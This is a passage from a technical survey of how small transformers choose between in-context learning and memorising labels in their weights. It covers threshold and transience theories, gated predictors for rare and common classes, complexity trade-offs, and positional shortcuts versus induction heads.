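$$z_{\text{ATT}} = w\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\ell_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{\beta\,x_j\cdot x_q}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\beta\,x_k\cdot x_q}},$$

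where $\ell_j$ is the label of example $j$. The probability of the label $+1$ is $\sigma(z_{\text{MLP}}+z_{\text{ATT}})$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Two numbers now describe everything that attention learns. The first, $\beta$, replaces the key-query matrix and sets how sharply attention concentrates on the matching example. The second, $w$, replaces the value matrix and sets how strongly the attended label affects the answer. ICL requires both to be large.

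This reduction is an assumption that has not been proved for the full transformer. There, attention's output passes through the MLP, so the two routes could interact in ways that a simple sum leaves out. Nguyen and Reddy assume that this interaction is small and that $\beta$ and $w$ capture most of what matters about attention. The simplified model does reproduce the threshold, the sudden jump and the later loss of ICL. Stronger evidence comes from predictions that Nguyen and Reddy derived from the simplified model and then tested on the full transformer.

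### How copying starts

Because the items are nearly perpendicular, $x_j\cdot x_q$ is close to 1 for the matching example and close to 0 for the others. The matching example therefore gets a fraction $e^\beta/(e^\beta+N-1)$ of the attention. With $N=100$, that fraction is 1% at $\beta=0$, 17% at $\beta=3$ and 80% at $\beta=6$.

At $\beta=0$, the attention head outputs $w$ times the average label in the prompt. That average contains a little information about the answer, because one of its 100 labels is correct and the other 99 cancel out on average. In the earlier first-step calculations, the value matrix learns to copy from the same kind of signal.

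To turn this into equations, let $\phi$ be the MLP's logit in favour of the correct label and $u$ the attention head's. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(\phi+u)$. Early in training $u$ is small. Its average is about $we^\beta/N$, and its average square is about $w^2/N$, which comes almost entirely from the labels of the other examples. Expanding the loss to second order in $u$ and averaging over prompts gives the approximation that Nguyen and Reddy use:

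$$L\approx L_{\text{MLP}}-\frac{c_1}{N}\Big(e^{\beta}w-\frac{c_2w^2}{2}\Big),\qquad c_1=\langle\sigma(-\phi)\rangle,\qquad c_2=1-\frac{\langle\sigma(-\phi)^2\rangle}{c_1}.$$

Here $L_{\text{MLP}}$ is the loss of the MLP on its own, and the angle brackets denote averages over the training items. The term $e^\beta w$ is the benefit of copying. The term with $w^2$ is the penalty for copying irrelevant labels along with the right one.

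The factor $c_1$ is the probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, averaged over the training set. As the MLP memorizes, $c_1$ falls from one half towards zero and $c_2$ rises from one half towards one.

Gradient descent changes $w$ and $\beta$ in proportion to the negative slope of the loss:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^\beta-c_2w\big),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^\beta.$$

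If both numbers start at zero, $\beta$ can't change at first, just as the key-query matrix has no gradient while the value matrix is zero. $w$ grows slowly, at rate $c_1/N$, and once $w$ is positive, $\beta$ grows too. A larger $e^\beta$ then speeds up the growth of both. This feedback produces the long plateau and the sudden jump.

Because $c_1$ multiplies both equations, memorization slows ICL. Once the MLP gives most of the right labels, copying them from the prompt would barely lower the loss, so $w$ and $\beta$ barely change. ICL has almost no effect on memorization at this stage, because the attention terms in the loss are of order $1/N$.

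### How long copying takes to develop

While $w$ is small, the term $c_2w$ hardly matters. Dropping it and dividing one equation by the other gives $d\beta/dw=w$. If $w$ starts at zero and $\beta$ at $\beta_0$, it follows that $w=\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}$, and the equation for $\beta$ becomes

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}\;e^\beta.$$

This equation has a solution that reaches infinity in finite time. Nguyen and Reddy take that time as the moment when the model acquires ICL. Integrating from $\beta_0$ to infinity gives

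$$N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}=I_K(t),\qquad I_K(t)=2\int_0^{t}c_1(t')\,dt'.$$

The left side is the amount of training that copying needs. The right side, $I_K(t)$, is the amount it has effectively had by time $t$, after allowing for the slowdown from memorization. If the MLP can't memorize anything, because every prompt contains new pairs, then $c_1$ stays at one half and $I_K(t)$ is simply $t$. The acquisition time is then

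$$t_{\text{ICL}}\approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}.$$

With $N=100$ and $\beta_0=0$, this is about 251 units of time, where a unit is a fixed number of training steps that the theory doesn't determine. Including the omitted term, with $c_2$ at one half, lengthens this time by about a tenth. If the MLP has meanwhile reduced its average error from 0.5 to 0.05, each training step contributes a tenth as much to $I_K$ as it did at the start.

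The formula is very sensitive to $\beta_0$, the initial value of $\beta$. Starting at $-0.5$ instead of 0 multiplies the acquisition time by 1.65. If $\beta_0$ follows a bell curve across runs, the acquisition times have a long tail of slow runs.

### From the acquisition time to the threshold

As the MLP memorizes, $c_1$ falls and $I_K(t)$ levels off. Its final value, $I_K(\infty)$, measures how long the MLP takes to memorize $K$ labels. The model acquires ICL only if

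$$t_{\text{ICL}}<I_K(\infty).$$

If memorization finishes too early, $w$ and $\beta$ stop growing before they are large enough, and further training doesn't help.

No existing theory gives $I_K(\infty)$ for an MLP of this kind, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it. They trained MLPs without attention on between 500 and 50,000 labels and found that $I_K(\infty)$ grows in proportion to $K^\nu$, with $\nu\approx0.7$. Memorizing ten times as many labels takes about five times as long. Setting the two sides of the condition equal then gives the threshold:

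$$K^*\propto N^{1/\nu}\,e^{-\beta_0/\nu}.$$

Doubling the number of examples in each prompt from 100 to 200 doubles the acquisition time, from 251 to about 501 units. The threshold grows by a factor of $2^{1/0.7}\approx2.7$, from roughly 10,000 pairs to 27,000. With 20,000 pairs, the model learns to copy if the prompts contain 100 examples but memorizes if they contain 200. Longer prompts make ICL less likely here because the model has to find the matching example among more irrelevant ones.

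The exponent $\nu$ was measured on one type of network, and other networks give different values. An exponent below one means that the network needs to see each item fewer times when there are more items to memorize. Attri and Guth (2026) observe this in *Memorization in image classification*, where they trained convolutional networks on photographs with random labels. The number of times a network had to see each image to reach 95% accuracy followed $a+b/n$, where $n$ is the number of images, $a$ is 34.7 and $b$ is about 75,000.

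According to this formula, going from 3,125 images to 50,000 lowers the presentations per image from about 59 to 36. Total training therefore grows tenfold for 16 times as many images, an exponent of 0.83. For still larger sets, the formula's exponent approaches one. If MLPs behaved the same way, doubling the prompt length would eventually only double the threshold, instead of multiplying it by 2.7.

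*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) studies how small generative models learn rules. In it, memorization time grows slightly faster than the number of training examples, with an exponent of 1.14. Whether the models learn a rule still depends on whether they find it before they memorize the examples. They failed to learn one of the harder rules from 1,024 or 2,048 examples because they memorized the examples first. With about 4,000 or more, memorization took long enough for the models to learn the rule.

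### Too little capacity, or too little time?

The same theory covers both explanations of the threshold. If the MLP lacks the capacity to memorize all $K$ labels, $c_1$ levels off above zero, so $I_K(t)$ grows without limit and the model always acquires ICL eventually. In this case, the threshold is the smallest $K$ that exceeds the MLP's capacity. If the MLP can memorize all of them, $I_K(\infty)$ can be finite, and the threshold depends on the relative speeds of memorizing and copying.

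When Nguyen and Reddy trained the MLP on its own, $I_K(t)$ levelled off for every $K$ from 500 to 50,000, a range that extends well beyond the threshold of about 10,000. The MLP could memorize 10,000 labels almost perfectly, so the full model still had room to memorize when it switched to copying.

An error that falls to zero does not guarantee that $I_K(\infty)$ is finite. If $c_1$ fell like $1/t$, for example, its integral would grow without bound, though only logarithmically. Nguyen and Reddy found experimentally that $c_1$ falls faster than $1/t$, but they did not prove it. Even with logarithmic growth, ICL would emerge too late to make much difference to a training run of ordinary length.

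Prompt length provides separate evidence against the capacity explanation. In the simplified model, the MLP receives only the unlabeled item, so the number of labels it can store doesn't depend on how many examples the prompt contains. If capacity set the threshold, the threshold should stay the same when $N$ changes, but in the experiments it rose steeply.

The data can also put the same network in the capacity-limited case. When item frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of one or less, most of the loss comes from rare items. The MLP never finishes memorizing them, so some gradient always remains for learning to copy. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that this is why skewed data favoured ICL in the Omniglot experiments of Chan, Santoro and colleagues.

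Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, find a similar competition in two-layer transformers that learn division modulo a prime number. These models can memorize the training examples or learn the general rule. The question about capacity is the same, although this isn't in-context learning, because the rule is also stored in the weights. Song and Ye estimated that their models can store about 0.785 bits per weight. They then measured how long memorization takes by training the models on random labels.

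Many small models had more than enough capacity to memorize the examples, yet they learned the rule without memorizing first. This happened as long as learning the rule took less time than memorizing random labels. Larger models memorized faster, and beyond a certain size they memorized first and generalized later. The size at which the two times were equal was correlated with the size at which models began to memorize first, though the two sizes differed by a consistent amount.

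They also found that memorization time depended mainly on the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill, and that it grew exponentially with that fraction. According to the fitted formula, data that fill 40% of the capacity take about nine times as many passes to memorize as data that fill 20%. A network can therefore become slow at memorizing long before it is full.

A diversity threshold can also arise without any difference in learning speed. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, study a layer with no softmax and no MLP. Each prompt contains examples of a linear function in $d$ dimensions, and the training set uses $k$ different functions. They calculate which weights minimize the loss, regardless of how training reaches them. With long prompts and plenty of data, the model does worse on new functions than on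 the training functions if $k$ is smaller than $d$. The gap shrinks linearly as $k$ grows and disappears at $k=d$.

Their threshold therefore doesn't depend on the initial weights or on how long training lasts. The linear model also memorizes differently. It has no separate place to store an answer, so it always uses the examples in the prompt, and training on too few functions only biases how it uses them. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the training of a similar model exactly. Each direction in weight space approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate determined by the training data. Some directions converge faster than others, but the model has no second network that can remove the error before attention learns.

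So the speed explanation applies to models that have a separate route for memorizing with enough capacity. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that a two-layer model can have both kinds of threshold at different values of $K$.

### Six predictions tested on the full transformer

Nguyen and Reddy tested the theory's predictions on the original one-layer transformer, with its complete matrices and with attention feeding into the MLP. For the most demanding test, they trained models with many combinations of $N$ and $K$ and located the threshold $K^*$ for each prompt length. The theory predicts that $K^*$ grows as a power of $N$ with exponent $1/0.7\approx1.43$, and the measured exponent was 1.41.

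The agreement is impressive because $\nu$ came from separate experiments on MLPs without attention, but it is less exact than it looks. Any $\nu$ between 0.65 and 0.75 rounds to 0.7, and those values would predict powers between 1.54 and 1.33. The result still clearly rules out both a threshold independent of $N$ and one proportional to $N$.

The experiment on acquisition time used new pairs at every training step, so that memorization was impossible. Acquisition time was measured as the time when accuracy on new items passed 95%, using about a hundred or more random seeds for each prompt length. The median time grew in proportion to $N$, and the distribution of times had the long tail that the theory predicts.

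Close to the threshold, small differences in the initial weights should decide whether a run ends in ICL or IWL. About 250 runs with $K=9{,}666$ confirmed this. Most either acquired ICL fairly early or had not acquired it after about 450,000 steps, with few in between. This happens because $I_K(t)$ rises quickly and then flattens, so a run acquires ICL late only if the training it needs falls within the narrow range that $I_K(t)$ covers on its flat part. Averaging over these runs would give a moderate ICL ability that hardly any single run had.

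A more surprising prediction concerns prompts with exactly 50 labels of each kind. Balancing the labels looks harmless, but it removes the signal that starts the learning of $w$. With uniform attention, the average label is now always zero, and the approximate loss becomes

$$L'\approx L_{\text{MLP}}-\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,(e^\beta-1).$$

If $w$ and $\beta$ are both zero, neither has a gradient. From small random values, they can both become positive, which leads to copying, or both become negative. If they are negative, attention avoids the matching example and the model reverses the sign of the labels it attends to. This helps slightly because the other 99 labels add up to the opposite of the correct one. But the signal is weak when attention is spread over 99 examples, so this solution is much worse than copying.

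In the experiment, balanced labels raised the threshold considerably. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 models for each $K$ and counted those with a final ICL accuracy above 75%. Even with 31,336 pairs, about three times the usual threshold, many models never acquired ICL, and some converged to intermediate solutions. With ordinary random labels, a slight majority of one label in the prompt makes that label slightly more likely to be the answer. The model first learns this crude rule, which makes $w$ positive and moves the model towards copying.

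The remaining prediction relates the losses on the two tests after a model has acquired ICL. On new items whose match is in the prompt, the copied label gives a loss of about $e^{-w}$. On a trained item without a match, attention still picks out whichever example happens to be most similar. Its label is right half the time, with almost no loss, and wrong half the time, with a loss of about $w$. The average is $w/2$, so

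$$L_{\text{IWL}}\approx-\tfrac12\log L_{\text{ICL}}.$$

For example, an ICL loss of 0.01 implies an IWL loss of about 2.3, while a model that ignored the prompt and guessed would have a loss of 0.69. The better a model is at copying, the more confidently it copies an irrelevant label when there is no match. After ICL has faded, the same relation should hold with the two losses swapped. Runs in which ICL faded followed the predicted curve closely.

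These tests support the theory under the conditions Nguyen and Reddy designed it for: two labels, one matching example, and items that hardly resemble each other. Two random items with 63 components typically have an overlap of about 0.13, which Nguyen and Reddy treat as zero. In very long prompts, these small overlaps would add up and the theory would fail, but they don't determine how long the prompt would have to be.

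### Why ICL can fade after the model has acquired it

Once the model copies well, its loss is small and the MLP has little left to learn from, so memorization becomes very slow but doesn't stop. If training also penalizes large attention weights, this slow memorization can eventually remove ICL. This is how Nguyen and Reddy explain the transience that Singh, Chan and colleagues had observed.

For simplicity, their calculation applies the penalty (weight decay) only to $w$, with strength $\lambda$. After the model has acquired ICL, the loss and the resulting change in $w$ are approximately

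$$L\approx c_3e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda w^2}{2},\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=c_3e^{-w}-\lambda w,\qquad c_3=\langle e^{-\phi}\rangle.$$

The number $c_3$ is about 1 before the MLP has memorized anything and falls as it memorizes. The benefit of copying pushes $w$ up and the penalty pushes it down, and the two balance when $we^w=c_3/\lambda$. The table shows this balance for $\lambda=0.001$, the value that Nguyen and Reddy used to show transience in the simplified model.

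| What the MLP has left to memorize ($c_3$) | Strength of copying ($w$) | Speed of memorization relative to no copying ($e^{-w}$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 0.034 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

At first, copying slows memorization by a factor of about 190. But as the MLP memorizes, copying becomes less useful and the penalty reduces $w$. A smaller $w$ slows memorization less. ICL has faded by the time $c_3$ is about as small as $\lambda$.

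Accuracy on new items may drop sooner than this, because a network that has memorized its training data also gives confident answers for items it has never seen. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels. The networks grew more confident on unfamiliar images while disagreeing more with one another. In a transformer, such arbitrary answers could outweigh the copied label even when attention still finds the right example.

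According to the theory, ICL lasts under several conditions:

- Without weight decay on the attention head, $w$ keeps growing, though ever more slowly, and ICL doesn't fade.
- If the MLP can't memorize the data well enough, $c_3$ stays above $\lambda$ and copying remains worth its cost.
- If the penalty is very weak, ICL would fade only after the end of any practical training run.

A penalty that is too strong prevents the model from acquiring ICL. In the full transformer, Nguyen and Reddy observed transience only when they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the MLP's weights. Among penalties that let ICL emerge and then fade, stronger ones made it fade sooner.

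This explanation doesn't completely fit the original observations. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, penalizing large weights prevented ICL from fading. Nguyen and Reddy point out that a penalty on the whole model also affects the MLP and may slow memorization, which could explain why the penalty helped. But that doesn't explain why ICL faded in the runs without the penalty, where the simplified model predicts it should last. The 12-layer model in those experiments doesn't cleanly separate copying from memorizing, so learning one could directly damage the other.

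Transience also occurs in a small model with a different task. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a self-attention layer followed by an MLP learns to classify from the examples in its prompt and then gradually loses the ability. When this ability peaks, the model's weights resemble a construction that solves the task by a learning step inside the prompt, but they no longer do by the end of training. So transience can involve a change in the weights that perform ICL, not just a stored answer outweighing a copied one.

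Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and transience by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They treat a trained transformer as a weighted mixture of two ideal predictors. One has memorized the training tasks, and the other uses only the general distribution they came from. The memorizing predictor's weight rises with its advantage in training loss and falls with its complexity. The loss advantage counts for more as training continues. Memorizing a longer list of tasks adds complexity, so greater task diversity favours the general predictor.

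Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the behaviour of transformers throughout training by fitting only three constants in each setting. In one setting, a classification task based on Nguyen and Reddy's, the mixture's predictions had an average agreement of 0.92 with the transformers'. The theory also predicts that the time until ICL fades grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in another setting, where the model estimates the mix of colours in an urn from the balls it has seen.

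The theory of Wurgaft and colleagues describes what the model does but not how gradient descent produces that behavior. Its formula doesn't contain the initial weights, so it can't explain why two runs on the same data near the threshold end up with opposite abilities. Nguyen and Reddy's equations can explain that, but they account for transience only if weight decay is included.

A difference between the two tasks may explain why only one theory needs weight decay. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the matching example is an exact copy, so perfect copying already brings the loss close to zero and memorizing barely lowers it further. Wurgaft and colleagues add random noise to the items. A model that has memorized the originals can identify a noisy item more reliably than one that compares two noisy versions, so memorizing lowers the loss even without a penalty on the attention weights. The same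 could apply to the Omniglot runs, where two drawings of the same character differ.

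## Rare and common inputs: which predictor has the smaller error

In Nguyen and Reddy's task, every item is equally common, and the outcome depends on how fast the model memorizes. Other theories are based instead on which method would make the smaller error given the data seen so far. That method can differ from one input to the next, so the same model may recall the labels of common items and copy the labels of rare ones from the prompt, as happened with skewed data in the first Omniglot experiments.

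### A gate between two predictors

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, build their model from two separate predictors and a gate. (They are a different group from Chan, Santoro and colleagues, who ran those Omniglot experiments.) A prompt $\tilde x$ has $L$ labeled examples followed by an unlabeled query $x$, and the answer is one of $C$ classes. The model's output is

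$$f(\tilde x)=\alpha(\tilde x)\,g(x)+\big(1-\alpha(\tilde x)\big)\,h(\tilde x),\qquad 0\le\alpha(\tilde x)\le1.$$

The in-weights predictor $g$ is a table with one row of class probabilities for each possible query. The in-context predictor $h$ averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query, as a softmax attention layer would. It also gives every class a small probability $\varepsilon$, so its loss can't become infinite. The gate $\alpha$ can take a different value for every prompt.

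### What each error depends on

The error of $g$ depends on $n$, the number of times the query has appeared in training. A standard way to fill in the table is to add half a count to each class, which gives class $i$ the probability $(n_i+\tfrac12)/(n+\tfrac C2)$, where $n_i$ counts its appearances as the label. The loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

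This bound describes the average over the first $n$ appearances. For large $n$, the excess on the next prediction alone is smaller, about $(C-1)/(2n)$.

More training on the same query doesn't help $h$ once its attention is in place. Its error depends on $k$, the number of labels in the prompt that differ from the right answer. Let $w$ be the total probability that $h$ gives to wrong classes, so that its loss is $-\log(1-w)$. If the items are vectors of length at most one and $B$ limits how sharply attention can concentrate, then

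$$(1-C\varepsilon)\frac{k}{k+(L-k)e^{2\sqrt B}}+(C-1)\varepsilon\;\le\;w\;\le\;(1-C\varepsilon)\frac kL+(C-1)\varepsilon.$$

The upper limit corresponds to uniform attention and the lower limit to the sharpest attention that $B$ allows. If the right label is missing from the prompt, the loss is $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ regardless of training.

Label noise can favour either predictor. Suppose there are two classes and each label is wrong with probability $p=0.1$. Recalling the usual label fails 10% of the time. If the errors in the example and the answer are independent, copying the label of a single matching example fails with probability $2p(1-p)$, or 18% of the time. If the example and the answer share the same random label, copying never fails.

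### A common class and a rare class

Chan, Chen and colleagues plot their bounds using ten classes, eight examples per prompt, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $B=1$. This example uses the same values and assumes that labels never vary. A common class supplies 18% of the training queries and a rare class supplies 2%, as in the transformer experiments described below.

With fixed labels, the loss of $g$ after $n$ appearances is exactly $\log\frac{n+5}{n+0.5}$. It starts at 2.30 and falls to 0.36 after ten appearances. If four of the eight labels in the prompt are irrelevant, the lowest loss $h$ can reach is 0.136.

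After 500 training examples, the common class has appeared 90 times and the rare class 10 times. The loss of $g$ is 0.05 for the common class and 0.36 for the rare one, so the ideal gate recalls the common label and copies the rare one. After 5,000 examples, the rare class has appeared 100 times and $g$'s loss on it has fallen to 0.04, so the gate recalls both labels.

| Irrelevant labels among the eight | Lowest loss of $h$ | Appearances before $g$ does better | Training examples needed, common class | Training examples needed, rare class |
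|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 496 | about 2,800 | about 25,000 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 158 | about 880 | about 7,900 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 31 | about 170 | about 1,550 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 5 | about 30 | about 250 |

The common class switches to IWL nine times sooner in every row because it is nine times as frequent. ICL fades here because the error of $g$ falls below that of $h$, even though $h$ never gets worse.

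The result in the top row depends on an artificial feature of the model. When all eight labels are right, $h$ has the larger error only because it assigns some probability to the other classes. With $\varepsilon=0$, $h$ would have no error, and $g$ could never do better. The model therefore doesn't explain the fading that Singh and colleagues observed, since copying could already solve their task. Chan, Chen and colleagues leave that case open.

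### How the gate could learn to choose

An ideal gate compares errors on new data, which aren't directly available during training. But if the model trains on one example at a time, each example is new when the model first predicts it. Chan, Chen and colleagues therefore replace the ideal gate with one that learns from the losses of $g$ and $h$ on each example.

The analysis uses regret, the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Cross-entropy is convex, so the loss of the mixture $f$ is at most the weighted average of the losses of $g$ and $h$. The regret of the whole model against the best possible table is therefore at most the regret of the gate plus the regret of $g$. Ordinary gradient methods can keep both regrets growing more slowly than the number of training examples, so the average excess loss goes to zero.

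However, the best gate in hindsight compares running totals of the losses, which include the early mistakes of $g$. In the example with four irrelevant labels, $g$ makes the smaller error after 31 appearances, but if $h$ works well from the start, the total loss of $g$ falls below that of $h$ only after about 147. A gate that follows the totals would keep using ICL for almost five times as many appearances as the table gives.

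The guarantee for the gate also weakens as the number of distinct prompts grows. Ten possible items in each of nine positions give a billion possible prompts, so the same prompt would rarely appear twice and the bound would be almost uninformative. A real gate has to treat similar prompts alike. Chan, Chen and colleagues add an assumption that makes this possible for continuous inputs.

### Transformers trained on common and rare classes

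To test the theory, Chan, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on five common classes, which supplied 90% of the queries, and five rare ones. Each item was a noisy copy of its class's vector. Each prompt contained one labeled example, which belonged to the query's class 90% of the time. They varied the amount of training data from 64 to about a million examples but kept the length of training at 50,000 updates.

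Two reference networks stand in for $h$ and $g$, one trained only on prompts with a relevant example and the other only on prompts without one. The test for ICL shifts the class labels so that the stored label is wrong and the prompt contains the right one.

As the training set grew, the in-weights reference network caught up with the in-context one, and the transformer stopped copying labels from the prompt. It stopped earlier for common classes than for rare ones, so at some training-set sizes it recalled common labels but still copied rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, ICL faded only at larger training sets.

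Doubling the noise in the items, from a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 per component, prevented ICL from fading. With 64 components, the noise vector is about three times as long as the class vector at the higher noise level, which makes recall unreliable. Copying is unaffected because a prompt with one example has only one label to copy, so the model doesn't need to recognize the item. The result fits the theory, but this is a much easier form of ICL than finding a match among 100 examples.

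On Omniglot, with 20 common characters, 1,603 rare ones and two examples per prompt, the transformer copied labels from the prompt only for rare characters, and this ability later faded. Each rare character appeared about 200 times over 100,000 steps, while a common character appeared that often within the first 200 steps. Any in-context learning for common characters may therefore have been too brief to observe.

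### Larger language models

Chan, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorize where eight people live. Four of the name-city pairs used real names, such as Kaitlyn and Kingston, and four used invented strings. The original model got none of the cities right. After fine-tuning, it recalled all four real cities and two of the invented ones.

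They then added a contradicting sentence before each question, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg." The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so only four times and gave the memorized city twice. For Kaitlyn, the probability of "Kingston" rose from almost zero to 0.89.

The other two answers were "Kxxh" and "Kjee", which appeared neither in the prompt nor in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning may therefore have damaged the model's ability to copy unfamiliar strings, as well as storing answers that compete with the prompt. When the false city was Toronto, the model almost always followed the prompt. The experiment is small, and it doesn't test the prediction about rare and common inputs because it doesn't vary how often each fact appears.

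In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) come closer to such a test. They gave 31 language models prompts that contradicted known facts, such as the capitals of countries. The models tended to give the memorized answer more often for entities that are common in text, as the error comparison predicts. But this effect disappeared in two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and rewording the question could change a model's reliance on memory by as much as 80 percentage points.

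### Weighing loss against complexity

The gated model has no preference between predictors apart from their errors. In the mixture that Wurgaft and colleagues fit to transformers, complexity counts as well. After $s$ training steps, the memorizing predictor has weight $p_M$ and the general one has weight $p_G$, with

$$\log\frac{p_M}{p_G}=\gamma\,s^{1-a}\,\Delta L-\Delta Q.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss, and $\Delta Q$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compress the code and data each predictor needs and take the smallest file size, which they raise to a fitted power $\beta$ before computing $\Delta Q$. The constants $\gamma$ and $a$ are also fitted.

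ICL gives way to memorization when the two terms are equal, at

$$s^*=\left(\frac{\Delta Q}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

If $a$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple this time. With very many tasks, the two predictors give almost the same answers, so $\Delta L$ approaches zero and $s^*$ grows without limit. Widening the feed-forward layer lowered the fitted $\beta$, so larger models memorized more readily.

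The weights in this formula are the same for every input, so the formula can describe a model that gradually changes from one strategy to the other, but not one that copies rare labels while recalling common ones. This limitation didn't matter in these experiments because the tasks were all equally likely.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, avoid fitted constants in one of the same settings, the task of estimating the mix of colours in an urn. They describe it as documents with $T$ words each, drawn from one of $D$ topics, where a topic is a fixed set of probabilities for $V$ words. A predictor that has to learn all the topics from $N$ documents has an average excess loss of about

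$$\frac{D(V-1)}{2NT}.$$

Each topic supplies about $NT/D$ training words, so the predictor becomes accurate once the training set has more than about $DV$ words. This is the same condition as for the table $g$, but with words in place of appearances. ICL needs only one rule for all topics, which is to count the words in the prompt and add one to each count. The amount of data needed to learn that rule doesn't depend on $D$.

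With 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, stored topics start to give the smaller error at around 128 documents. Doubling the number of topics doubles that figure but does not change when ICL starts. One-layer transformers closely matched both predictions.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that ICL must eventually fade as the training set grows, unless something limits the model or its training. Gibson and colleagues instead hypothesize that their two-layer model never memorizes above a certain task diversity. Experiments can't easily settle this, because the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues also allows ICL to outlast any practical training run.

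In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 linear regression tasks. The sets had the same mean and covariance and differed mainly in kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic. With typical kurtosis, the transformer generalized and then memorized. With 30% of that kurtosis, it memorized later, and with none it kept generalizing throughout training. This result is harder to explain by the complexity of a list of tasks, because all three sets had the same number of tasks.

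Turnbull and Simon derive their explanation from kernel regression, a method whose features are fixed in advance. Kernel regression learns simple statistics of the training tasks before complicated ones, and a predictor that uses only the simple ones happens to work on new tasks too. On this view, ICL is unfinished memorization, and it can fade without competition between separate circuits.

### Heavy-tailed training data

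Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find that training on more unusual tasks involves a trade-off for ICL, even if rare cases encourage it. They represent each task by a vector $\theta$ and compare drawing tasks from a bell curve with drawing them from heavier-tailed distributions, in which extreme tasks are more likely.

For an ideally trained model, they prove that the error in identifying the true task $\theta^*$ from $T$ examples is at most about a constant times $\log(1/\pi(\theta^*))/T$, where $\pi$ is the density of training tasks. For one-dimensional tasks with variance one, $\log(1/\pi)$ at five standard deviations from the average is 13.4 for a bell curve and 7.0 for a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed choice. At one standard deviation, the bell curve is slightly better, with 1.4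 against 1.8.

With heavy tails, however, the model needs more training tasks before it performs as well on new tasks as on those it was trained on. Azizian and Hasan confirmed both effects with six-layer transformers on linear regression. Heavy-tailed training gave the lowest error on tasks far from the average when the supply of training tasks was unlimited, but this advantage disappeared when there were few.

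Azizian and Hasan connect the trade-off to the Omniglot experiments, where skewed frequencies helped ICL only up to a point. The connection is loose because "tail" has two meanings. The tail of a Zipf distribution consists of items that seldom recur, which makes them hard to memorize, while the tail in Azizian and Hasan's model consists of tasks far from the average, regardless of how often they recur in training.

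### When the better predictor never develops

All these comparisons assume either that the in-context predictor is capable or that training finds the best solution. Chan, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the difficulty of learning $h$, and one of their experiments shows why that difficulty matters. They gave the in-context reference network four examples per prompt, exactly one of them relevant. The network could have solved the task by matching and copying, but it memorized the classes instead.

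In the Omniglot runs with the most image noise, the in-weights reference network never made fewer errors than the in-context one, but the transformer lost in-context learning as the training set grew. The theory doesn't predict this loss.

When both methods can reach zero error, comparing their final errors can't predict which one the transformer will use. Chan, Chen and colleagues trained transformers for millions of steps on noise-free data whose prompts always contained a relevant example. ICL lasted in the artificial task, which had one example per prompt, but partly faded on Omniglot, which had two. They suggest that the outcome depends on the relative difficulty of the two methods, but they had no reliable way to measure that difficulty.

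## Remembering a position against matching a word: the effect of varied training data

The theories so far contrast copying from the prompt with recalling an answer from the weights. But a model can also combine the two, by memorizing where in the prompt the answer usually is and copying from that position. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, work out when a one-layer transformer memorizes a position and when it learns to find the answer by matching words. The outcome depends mainly on how much the distances between words vary in the training data.

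### The copying task and its two solutions

Every training sequence consists of $\ell$ irrelevant words, a trigger word, the answer, another $\ell$ irrelevant words, and the trigger again. The model has to predict that the answer comes next. The vocabulary has $N$ words, of which $N_{\text{trg}}$ are triggers. Each sequence has a random trigger, a random answer, and a distance $\ell$ drawn with probability $q_\ell$.

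With $\ell=3$ and the trigger "to", a prompt might be "cat lamp sky to Mary tree cup road to". A model can find "Mary" in two ways:

- **Matching:** find the earlier "to" and copy the word after it, as an induction head does.
- **The positional shortcut:** notice that the prompt has nine words and copy the fifth. In a prompt of length $T=2\ell+3$, the answer is always at position $(T+1)/2$.

Both methods read the answer from the prompt, because the weights can't store an answer that changes at random from one sequence to the next. The shortcut uses the weights to store the answer's position in the prompt.

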